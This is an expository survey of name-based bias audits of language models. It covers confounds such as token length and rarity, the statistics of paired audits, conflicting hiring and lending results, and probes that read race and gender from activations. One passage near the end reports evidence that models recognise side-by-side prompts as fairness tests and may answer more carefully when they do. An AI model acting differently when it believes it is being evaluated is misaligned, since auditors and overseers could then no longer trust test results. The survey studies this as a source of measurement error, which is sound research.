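Someone who audited only the middle layer would have concluded that the models favour single-token names in hiring, but the models' word choices favour split names. The fellowship gap at the output is too small to distinguish from zero. Nayeem and Rafiei steered the models with directions built from adjectives, which changed the models' later choices between two candidates. This shows that directions such as "competent" affect decisions, but not that splitting a name does. The matched pairs also cannot prove that token length causes the gaps, because Nayeem and Rafiei could not observe how often each name appeared in the training text.

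### Class, age and famous namesakes

According to Fryer and Levitt, the link between distinctively Black names and social class was weak until the late 1970s and grew in the 1980s and 1990s, when mothers who chose such names were increasingly young, poor and unmarried. They also found that among Black women of the same age and education living in the same postal area, those with names that no White person had were 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than those with names equally common in both groups. A name can therefore give information about a person's background that is not on her résumé.

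In the best-known list of audit names, Bertrand and Mullainathan's, mothers' education differs along with race. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, sorted names from the list by the education of the mothers who chose them. In one racial group, 11 of 18 names fell in the highest education band, compared with none of the 14 names in the other group.

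Some current models make the same association. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models to rate the names in its audit. All four identified the intended race every time. One rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen rated none of them that way. No model gave a White name that rating. Some of the models also rated the Black names as less familiar. An auditor using these names would therefore vary race, class and familiarity together in one model, but mostly race in another. However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) argues that a model's association of a name with high status does not necessarily affect its decisions.

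Names associated with a race can also be associated with an age because naming customs changed. Over about seven years in the early 1970s, the median name given to Black girls born in segregated parts of California went from twice as common among Black children as among White children to more than twenty times as common. Names that became popular after this change belong mostly to people born since. A lender's model might associate such a name with a younger applicant and a shorter credit history, even if it ignored race.

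Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several of these factors at once. They gave five small open-weight models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. They used 300,000 answers to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the chance that a model would choose a name. The table gives the range of these estimates across the five models in log-odds, where 0 means no effect and 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.

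| Attribute of the name | Effect on being chosen |
|---|---|
| Male rather than female | −0.79 to −0.25 |
| From the 1980s rather than the 2010s | −0.07 to 0.64 |
| More popular | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| More strongly associated with White people | −0.06 to 0.19 |

Race had the smallest effect, and it was slightly negative in the Llama and Gemma models. All these effects were smaller than the models' tendency to choose whichever name came first, so an audit that shows two candidates together has to vary their order. Token length had no visible effect.

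The task and the choice of names limit what we can conclude about audits from these numbers. One sentence describes a person going to a 20th high school reunion. A name from the 1980s is the better guess there, so some of the age effect is sensible inference. The names were also all popular, so they included few of the rare names, split into many tokens, that distinguish many Black women from White men. A test without those names could easily miss an effect of frequency or token length.

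Famous people can affect how a model treats everyone who shares their first name. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave the largest version of GPT-2 only the word "Donald", and the model assigned a 71% probability to "Trump" as the next word. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%. The model's continuations of "Donald is a" had an average negativity score of 0.55, compared with 0.33 across all names. Shwartz and colleagues also swapped the names of two people in reading-comprehension questions. RoBERTa's answers changed in 9.8% of cases overall, but in 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary and in 19.6% when one was Emily.

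These models are old, and some training removed most of the effect. For example, a version of RoBERTa trained on a different task changed only 2.5% of its answers. Fame has no fixed relation to race or gender, so it matters mainly when the list of names is short. If each group has ten names and a famous namesake lowers the approval rate for one name by 20 points, that group's average falls by 2 points. Reporting results for each name would reveal this.

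### A racial gap from token length alone

A confound can produce a racial gap. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants with one-token names and 50% of those with longer names, regardless of race. Suppose also that 80% of the White names and 30% of the Black names in the auditor's list are one token long.

| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, one-token names | 60% | 60% | 0 |
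| Approval, longer names | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Share of names with one token | 80% | 30% | |
| Approval, all names | 58% | 53% | 5 points |

The pooled rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58% for White names and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 50 = 53% for Black names. In general, the gap is the difference in the share of one-token names multiplied by the effect of having a one-token name, here 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

Whether this gap counts as bias depends on what the auditor wants to know. An applicant called Lakisha is harmed equally whether the model marks her down for her race or for the way its tokenizer splits her name. US employment law has long recognised this kind of harm. As Fryer and Levitt note, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it has a disparate impact on Black people. They think that selecting job applicants by name would probably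 be illegal even if names predicted productivity. In lending, a company could not defend using token length to measure creditworthiness.

So the gap is a bias in the model's results, and an auditor who adjusted for token length and reported no gap would hide it. The adjustment is still useful for finding the cause, which determines the remedy. Removing the model's representation of race would not help here, because the model does not use one. A remedy aimed only at Black applicants would also miss a White applicant called Emilee, whose name a tokenizer may split even though it keeps Emily whole. An and Rudinger similarly argue that attributing the bias to the tokenizer would not settle the fairness concerns but could suggest a technical solution.

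The 5-point gap applies to the auditor's list, and the share of one-token names may be different among real applicants. If 60% of real Black applicants had one-token names, compared with 80% of White applicants, the gap would be only 2 points. To estimate the harm to real applicants, an auditor has to weight each name by how many applicants have it.

### How confounds enter a demographic direction

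The same arithmetic applies inside the model. Because a demographic direction is a difference of averages, it includes every way in which the two lists of names differ on average. Suppose, as a simplification, that each attribute of a name adds its own direction to the activations. Then

$$\mu = r + \sum_k d_k v_k,$$

where $r$ is the direction for race itself, $v_k$ is the direction for confound $k$, and $d_k$ is the average difference in that confound between the Black and the White names.

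In the invented example, 70% of the Black names and 20% of the White names are longer than one token. Let $v$ be the change in activations when a name is longer than one token. If the model does not represent race at all, $r$ is zero and $\mu = 0.5v$, so the researcher would still find a "race direction". A probe that reads only token length would classify 70% of the Black names and 80% of the White names correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% from guessing.

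Steering would not help find the mistake either. Steering at strength 1 adds half the effect of a longer name. If approval responds in proportion, the approval rate falls by 5 points, which equals the approval gap between the names. The direction would then predict race, affect decisions and account for the whole racial gap, even though the model has no representation of race.

Researchers also met this problem with word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word by one fixed list of numbers. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) found that changing how often "boy" occurred in the training text shifted the gender direction computed from "boy" and "girl". *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that, in one widely used set of embeddings, the most common words tended to score as male and the rarer ones as female.

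### Checks

The most direct check that can help separate race from the other things that change with a name is to match each Black name with a White name of similar frequency and the same token length. Auditors have to do this separately for each model, since BERT keeps "Nancy" whole while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". Enough suitable names can also be hard to find. An and Rudinger wanted 30 one-token names for each group, but with GPT-2's tokenizer they found only 12 for Black women. These 12 are not typical of Black women's names and may signal race less clearly. Auditors can also vary class deliberately instead of matching on it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) did this in Chile by combining each gender with high- and low-status names.

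Regression uses all the names. The researcher calculates a score $s_i$ for each name, such as its position along the demographic direction, and fits

$$s_i = a + b\,\text{Black}_i + c\,\log(\text{frequency}_i) + d\,\text{tokens}_i + e_i.$$

If $b$ is large without the frequency and token terms but close to zero with them, the score mostly reflects those confounds. For example, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used word embeddings of tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas to measure how much more closely each area's language associated White names than Black names with pleasant words. The measure had a correlation of 0.23 with residents' scores on a psychological test of implicit racial bias. Controlling for poverty, education, population and region left the correlation at 0.22. Controlling only for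 how often Black names appeared relative to White ones reduced it to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, so the measure had mostly reflected how rare Black names were in each area.

Regression has limits too. If nearly all the Black names are rare and nearly all the White names are common, the data contain few comparisons that could separate race from frequency, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the relationship. Most developers also do not publish their training text, so researchers have to estimate how often a name appears in it.

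The last check is to build a direction for rarity within one racial group by subtracting the average activation for common White names from the average for rare White names. Since all these names are White, this direction should mostly reflect rarity. If the demographic direction points the same way, it may also largely reflect rarity.

In the earlier toy example, the demographic direction was (1, 3), and only the first number affected approval. Suppose the rarity direction is (0, 2). The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$. Subtracting the part of the demographic direction that lies along the rarity direction leaves (1, 0), so rarity accounts for most of the demographic direction's length but none of its effect on approval. A researcher should therefore steer with the remainder before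 dismissing the demographic direction as a confound.

The subtraction can also remove too much. If the model associates rare White names with Black people slightly more than it does common White names, the rarity direction will contain some racial information. Choosing rare and common names with the same share of White bearers reduces this risk.

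## What have name audits of language models' answers found?

Name audits of language models have produced conflicting results. Some found that models favour White names or men's names, others found the reverse, and several recent ones found no reliable difference. The audits used different models and tasks, and many of the gaps are so small that an auditor needs statistical tests to tell them from chance.

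### Early results in both directions

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for the person's used bicycle, what starting salary to offer them, or how likely they were to win an election. They wrote 42 prompt templates, filled each with 40 names and repeated every prompt 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers. In most scenarios the advice was less favourable for Black names than for White names, and for women's names than for men's. It was least favourable for Black women's names. Five other models gave broadly similar results.

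The gaps depended on what else was in the prompt. When the prompt included a $500 list value for the bicycle, the suggested offers were almost the same for every group. Descriptive details reduced the gaps less reliably. Adding a house's size and location created a racial gap that was absent without those details, and some of GPT-4's answers relied on the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

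Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found gaps in the opposite direction. They took résumés and interview transcripts from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. They changed pronouns and other signs of race and gender along with the names, so the gaps are not purely an effect of names.

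An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) changed only first names in a third early audit, *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application, but didn't tell the models what the outcome was. Across 300 names and more than two million emails, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in many settings, while Black women had above-average rates in three of the five models.

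### The statistics of a paired audit

As before, the gap in approval rates is $(b-c)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of pairs, and $b$ and $c$ count the pairs that the model approves under the White name only and under the Black name only. Its standard error (SE) measures how much the gap would typically vary if the auditor repeated the audit with new applications:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}.$$

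This follows from scoring each pair 1 if it counts towards $b$, −1 if it counts towards $c$, and 0 otherwise. The gap is then the average score. The squared scores add up to $b+c$, so the variance of the scores is $(b+c)/n - ((b-c)/n)^2$. Dividing this by $n$ gives the variance of the average, and the square root of that is the standard error.

In an invented audit of 1,000 pairs with $b = 50$ and $c = 30$, the gap is 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is $\sqrt{80 - 0.4}/1{,}000$, or about 0.89 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.25 to 3.75 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that the model favours the White names, but the gap could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

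Pairing makes this interval much narrower. If the auditor had given the White names to one set of 1,000 applications and the Black names to another, and the model had approved about half of each, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the interval for the same 2-point gap would run from −2.4 to 6.4. In the paired audit, the strength of the applications cancels within each pair, so only the 80 discordant pairs contribute much uncertainty.

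### Results for newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) matched fictitious candidates to about 6,000 real US job postings and asked 14 models whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. Every model judged 24,024 pairs that differed only in the candidate's name. The names came from lists used in earlier audits of employers by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. The table shows results for four of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names.

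| Model | Released | Yes for White name only | Yes for Black name only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |

Gao and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling the job postings. For GPT-3.5, the formula above gives the same interval to two decimal places. GPT-3.5's gap is about the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

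None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023.

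GPT-OSS's decisions differed in 11.7% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5, but the differences almost cancelled out, leaving an overall gap close to zero. These differences do not necessarily reflect race, because the model may respond to individual names, or its answers may vary even when the prompt stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same by asking models the same question repeatedly. One model changed its decision on strong opioids in 16% of comparisons between identical prompts, and in 19% of comparisons where the patient's name was replaced with one from a different group.

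In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that bias depended on race and gender together. In their summary for VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with the same qualifications. According to the 2024 preprint, they generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs by randomly combining details from real ones. As in the field experiments, they then randomly assigned each résumé a name distinctive of Black or White men or women, but they did not pair the résumés.

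Two audits from late 2026 found no reliable difference between names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit applications and descriptions of emergency patients. Only the names varied, with five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Without a correction, about two of the 36 would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if names had no effect.

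Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on pain cases, asking for a pain rating and a decision about opioids. They used names in one condition and explicit labels such as "Black woman" in another. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six used explicit labels and favoured Black patients.

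The hiring and lending audits tested for bias against people the model evaluates, but ChatGPT may also store its user's name, so OpenAI tested whether that name changes the answers the user gets. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real users' opening messages and generated new answers with different user names attached, covering six models and 66 common tasks. They used another language model to assess whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary at random, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of harmful ones, just as $c$ is subtracted from $b$.

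Eloundou and colleagues found that the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random English prompts. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories. They found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. Their results for racial stereotypes are less certain, because the judging model's ratings matched human ratings less closely for race than for gender.

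### Names as the unit of sampling

The formula for the standard error assumes that the pairs are independent, but auditors usually reuse the same names. If an auditor matches each of ten Black names with a different White name and tries each pair on 100 applications, the audit has 1,000 pairs of applications but only ten pairs of names. If the model responds unusually badly to one of the White names, this affects all 100 pairs that contain the name, and adding more applications does not average it out.

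Let $J$ be the number of name pairs, $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation of the true gap from one name pair to another, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the remaining variation between applications. If every name pair appears equally often, then

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}.$$

If the invented audit used ten name pairs and $\sigma_u$ is 3 points, the standard error rises from 0.89 to about 1.3 points and the interval widens to roughly −0.5 to 4.5, so the gap could be zero. Even with a million pairs of applications, the standard error would stay at about 0.95 points, because only more names can shrink the first term. The narrower interval is correct for an auditor who cares only about those 20 names, but not for one who wants to draw conclusions about Black and White names in general.

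Several audits suggest that individual names affect models' answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 36 names to examine how much models chose to invest. Sampling noise accounted for only about a third to a half of the variance between names of the same origin and gender. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 direct comparisons, although the researchers had picked names that would not suggest different races.

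In Young and Matthews's audit, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated patients' pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but this apparent racial difference came mostly from one name. The audit used two White men's names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. With Greg Baker alone, the audit would have suggested a bias against White men in Gemma's pain ratings. The differences are small and Young and Matthews did not test them formally, so even the lower ratings for Greg Baker may be due to chance.

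The same concern applies to the larger audits. Gao and colleagues resampled job postings but not names, so their intervals don't show how the results might change with other names. Salinas and colleagues compared the results for each name and concluded that the gaps did not come from a few outliers. But every Black name in their audit had the surname Washington and every White name had the surname Becker. If GPT-4 responded to something about these surnames other than race, the effect would appear under every first name.

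Results do not always vary this much from name to name, though. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their main analyses with each of their 40 names left out in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. An auditor can learn how much results depend on individual names only by using several names per group and reporting the results for each.

### What a null result rules out

"No significant difference" can mean that any difference is tiny or that the audit could not have detected a large one. The interval around the estimate helps distinguish these cases. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test with yes-or-no answers found a gap of 0.2 percentage points between Black and White names, and the interval excluded gaps larger than about half a point. In Young and Matthews's first study, which had only six cases, the results for opioids could not exclude differences of about 20 points.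 Neither gap was significant, but only the hiring test gives much reassurance that any gap is small.

An equivalence test can make a null result informative. The auditor chooses in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the interval for the estimated difference lies entirely within that margin. Using 50 cases written by a clinician, Young and Matthews found that all differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For the decision to offer an opioid, covering every difference required a margin of 16 percentage points.

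Another check is to plant a bias of known size and see whether the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the rankings of emergency patients. When they planted a disparity of 0.50, they recovered 0.48. They could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, so their audit could have missed a small bias.

An audit can also produce a null result because its names signal race only weakly. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify the race and gender of their fictitious applicants, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run this check. Their names came from Elder and Hayes's database, and the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested rarely identified that database's Black first names as Black. Full names may signal race more clearly, but the null result is weaker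 evidence about race than about these particular names.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the models explains part of the conflict, since Gao and colleagues found such different results for GPT-3.5 and its successors. But audits of GPT-3.5 also disagree with each other:

| Audit | Task given to GPT-3.5 | Race favoured | Gender favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Advice in the form of a number | White | Men |
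| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating real applications from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian | Women |
| An, Acquaye and colleagues | Writing an acceptance or rejection email | Little difference between Black and White | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | White | Men |

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which could explain some of the differences between audits' results. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version. One found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found none, so an audit's design must also affect its results.

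The direction of the bias an audit finds can depend on what the model is asked about a résumé. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 120 résumés. They used men's and women's names in one experiment, and gender-neutral names followed by pronouns in another. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, and usually rated women as more qualified. But when asked what salary to offer, five of the seven models offered women less.

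The size of a gap also depends on how close the decision is. When An, Acquaye and colleagues described applicants as "highly qualified", the model Mistral 7B accepted 98.5% of both White men and White women, and it accepted almost nobody described as "not qualified". For "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women. A small shift in the model's margin can change a decision only if the application is near the threshold, so an audit with mostly strong or weak applicants will find little difference between groups.

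A number in the prompt can have a similar effect by largely determining the answer. This is probably why stating the bicycle's value removed the gaps in Salinas and colleagues' audit. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. The name could therefore have almost no effect, so they left the rating out of the main study.

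Rankings can make small preferences look large. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated a system that ranks résumés by how well they match a job. According to the University of Washington, the three models they tested favoured White names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These figures measure how often one group ranked higher, not by how much. If two résumés would both earn a 4 out of 5, a ranking still has to put one first, and a slight but consistent preference could decide which one every time.

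Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the direction of bias could reverse depending on whether a model judges candidates one at a time or side by side. In an earlier audit by Martin Lukk, models dividing up charitable aid had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage, but they allowed ties, and a reversal might still appear if models were forced to choose. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference, or more. Being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the data are not sufficient to establish which is larger.

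Vohra and Ravikiran's test of prompt wording shows how easily an auditor can create a false effect. With one reworded instruction, Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and White names 3.43. But a flaw in the schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications, which scored 0.43 points lower than those paired with White names even under the original wording. After they corrected for this, changing the wording had no detectable effect.

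The choice of comparison group can also make results misleading. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One Claude model rated two of the résumés higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a Gemini model rated another résumé lower with a name from any of the three groups. These are effects of adding a name and do not show that either model prefers one race to another.

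In the 2025 version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that some models favour women and minorities because training meant to reduce bias overcorrects. Developers do this training after a model has learned to predict text, partly to reduce bias and partly to make it give answers that people prefer. Gerszberg and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the higher hiring rates of women.

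The evidence for this is indirect. The shift that Gao and colleagues found between older and newer models fits the hypothesis, but developers changed much else over those years. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after the later training and found that it reduced harmful gender stereotypes by a factor of roughly 3 to 12, which moved the models towards zero bias but not past it. A direct test would be to run the same hiring audit on one model before and after the training.

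Models may also answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the prompts they had been given earlier and asked what the prompts were for. The models described 89% of the prompts with four identical applications under different names as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the prompts with a single application. Recognising the test therefore more plausibly explains results from side-by-side comparisons than from paired audits, which submit each version of an application separately.

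## Do models represent race and gender when they read a name?

The first evidence that software picks up race and gender from names came from word embeddings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort names and words as fast as they can. Psychologists take a quick response to a pairing as a sign that people find the two similar. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosine similarity. They scored each name by subtracting its average similarity to unpleasant words from its average similarity to pleasant ones, then compared the scores of White and Black names.

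In embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, White names were more closely associated with pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than Black names were. The difference was 1.41 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. With the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, the difference was 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The embeddings also contained accurate information about gender. For names that both men and women use, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a name's closeness to female words and the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census.

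The results were less consistent in models that compute a new activation for a name in each sentence. Tan and Celis (2019) ran dozens of these tests in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*. In word embeddings, 73% of the gender tests and 60% of the race tests were significant, compared with 32% and 58% in the smaller version of BERT and 24% and 42% in the smallest GPT-2. The measured effect also depended on which activation they used. In the smallest GPT-2, the association of men's names with career and women's names with family ranged from −0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 1.81 in word embeddings.

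These tests measure whether a name lies near words like "pleasant" or "career". A probe tests more directly whether the name's demographic group can be predicted from the activation.

### Building a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model represents race. She runs the same mortgage application under 100 Black and 100 White names and labels each run with the name's group. She saves one activation from each run, so she has to choose a layer and a token. In the first layers, the activation at the name may reflect little more than its spelling. The best layer isn't known in advance, so researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and keep the most accurate one.

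The usual probe is a logistic regression. It turns an activation $h$ into a score $w \cdot h + b$ and the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{Black}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to make the correct labels probable, with a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction in activation space.

The auditor then has to test the probe on names it was not trained on. With 2,880 numbers per activation and only 200 names, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Choosing the best of 40 layers by their scores on the test names would also inflate the result. Nayeem and Rafiei avoided this in their study of tokenizers by making all such choices on one set of names before scoring a second set.

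Researchers often report the result as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that a randomly chosen name from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen name from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three Black names score 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, and three White names score −1.2, −0.3 and 0.6. Of the nine pairs, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

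If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the AUC depends only on $s$, the distance between the group means in standard deviations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) gives the formula as $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance between the groups | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
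| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.998 |

The AUC barely changes once the distance exceeds about 4. Hai and Li trained probes on sentences with explicit markers, such as "White person" and "Black person", for four attributes in each of six models. All 24 AUCs rounded to 1.000, although the distances ranged from about 8 to 40. An AUC near 1 therefore cannot show which of two models separates the groups more.

### Memorised names and shared spellings

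A probe can succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words.

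A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

An auditor can do the same with names by flipping a coin for each one and training a second probe to predict the results. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such tasks do not resemble natural language, because the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. This objection is weaker for name audits, because the auditor is worried that the probe is memorising names.

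Testing on new names removes the problem of memorisation, because memorising the old names' labels doesn't help the probe predict labels assigned at random to new ones. But new names can resemble old ones. If a tokenizer gives Lakisha and Nakisha the same last piece, a probe trained on Lakisha could classify Nakisha correctly even if the model had learned nothing about who has that name. The auditor should therefore hold out whole families of similar names, keeping Lakisha with Nakisha and Emily with Emilee.

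She can also check how much she could predict from spelling alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short strings of letters from the input, without any language model, and compared them with published probes. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variation in location, while a probe on the largest Llama 2 model explained 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probe 36%, so the probe was barely better than spelling.

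Garg's comparison casts even more doubt on well-known evidence that chatbots represent their users. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a Llama 2 chatbot to read a user's gender, age, education and class from a conversation. Their probe for gender was 94% accurate, but Garg's classifier reached 92% from the wording alone. For education, the classifier did slightly better than the probe, with 97% against 96%. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and the attribute was obvious from the text. Garg notes that the chatbot may still represent its user, but these accuracies cannot establish that it does.

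A probe can pass such checks. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) studies models writing academic text as people of different nationalities.

The probe identified the persona's nationality with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 49.9% with shuffled labels and 37.1% for a classifier that used only the words of the text. When the training and test prompts came from different families, accuracy exceeded 84% in five of six combinations and fell to 59% in the other.

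### From explicit statements to names

A more demanding test is to train the probe on something other than names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 short dialogues in which users state their gender, race and class, with every combination equally common. Each dialogue also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to learn which description belongs to the user. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages and added 500 ordinary questions and coding tasks that reveal nothing about the user.

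They ran these prompts through four open models: Magistral 24B (Mistral, France), Qwen3 14B (Alibaba, China), and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B (both from the US). At every layer, they saved the last token's activation and trained one logistic regression probe per attribute. The best layer was the 20th of 40 in Magistral and the 33rd of 40 in Qwen. At each model's best layer, the average AUC on explicit statements was 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for the much smaller OLMo. The probes still worked when users only implied their gender, for example by calling themselves a husband or wife.

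Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name. They took 50 first names for each sex and 50 surnames for each race from census records, and wrote 25 introductions for each name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames. The two racial groups of surnames are about three standard deviations apart by the earlier formula. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the same pattern in the other three models.

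This is stronger evidence than a probe trained on names would provide. A probe trained on two lists of names can rely on token length, rarity or familiar spellings, but this one was trained on dialogues that offered no such shortcuts. For it to succeed on surnames, a Black surname has to move the activation in roughly the same direction as the statement "I'm Black" does. A classifier given only the text of the dialogues would have almost no basis for classifying surnames.

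Garg tested this kind of transfer with true and false statements. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements were Spanish translations, a classifier using only the wording was 49% accurate, no better than guessing. Probes on two Llama 2 models were 97% accurate.

Representations of gender also seem to be graded. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) placed 470 first names along a gender direction and found that their positions followed the real share of women among people with each name.

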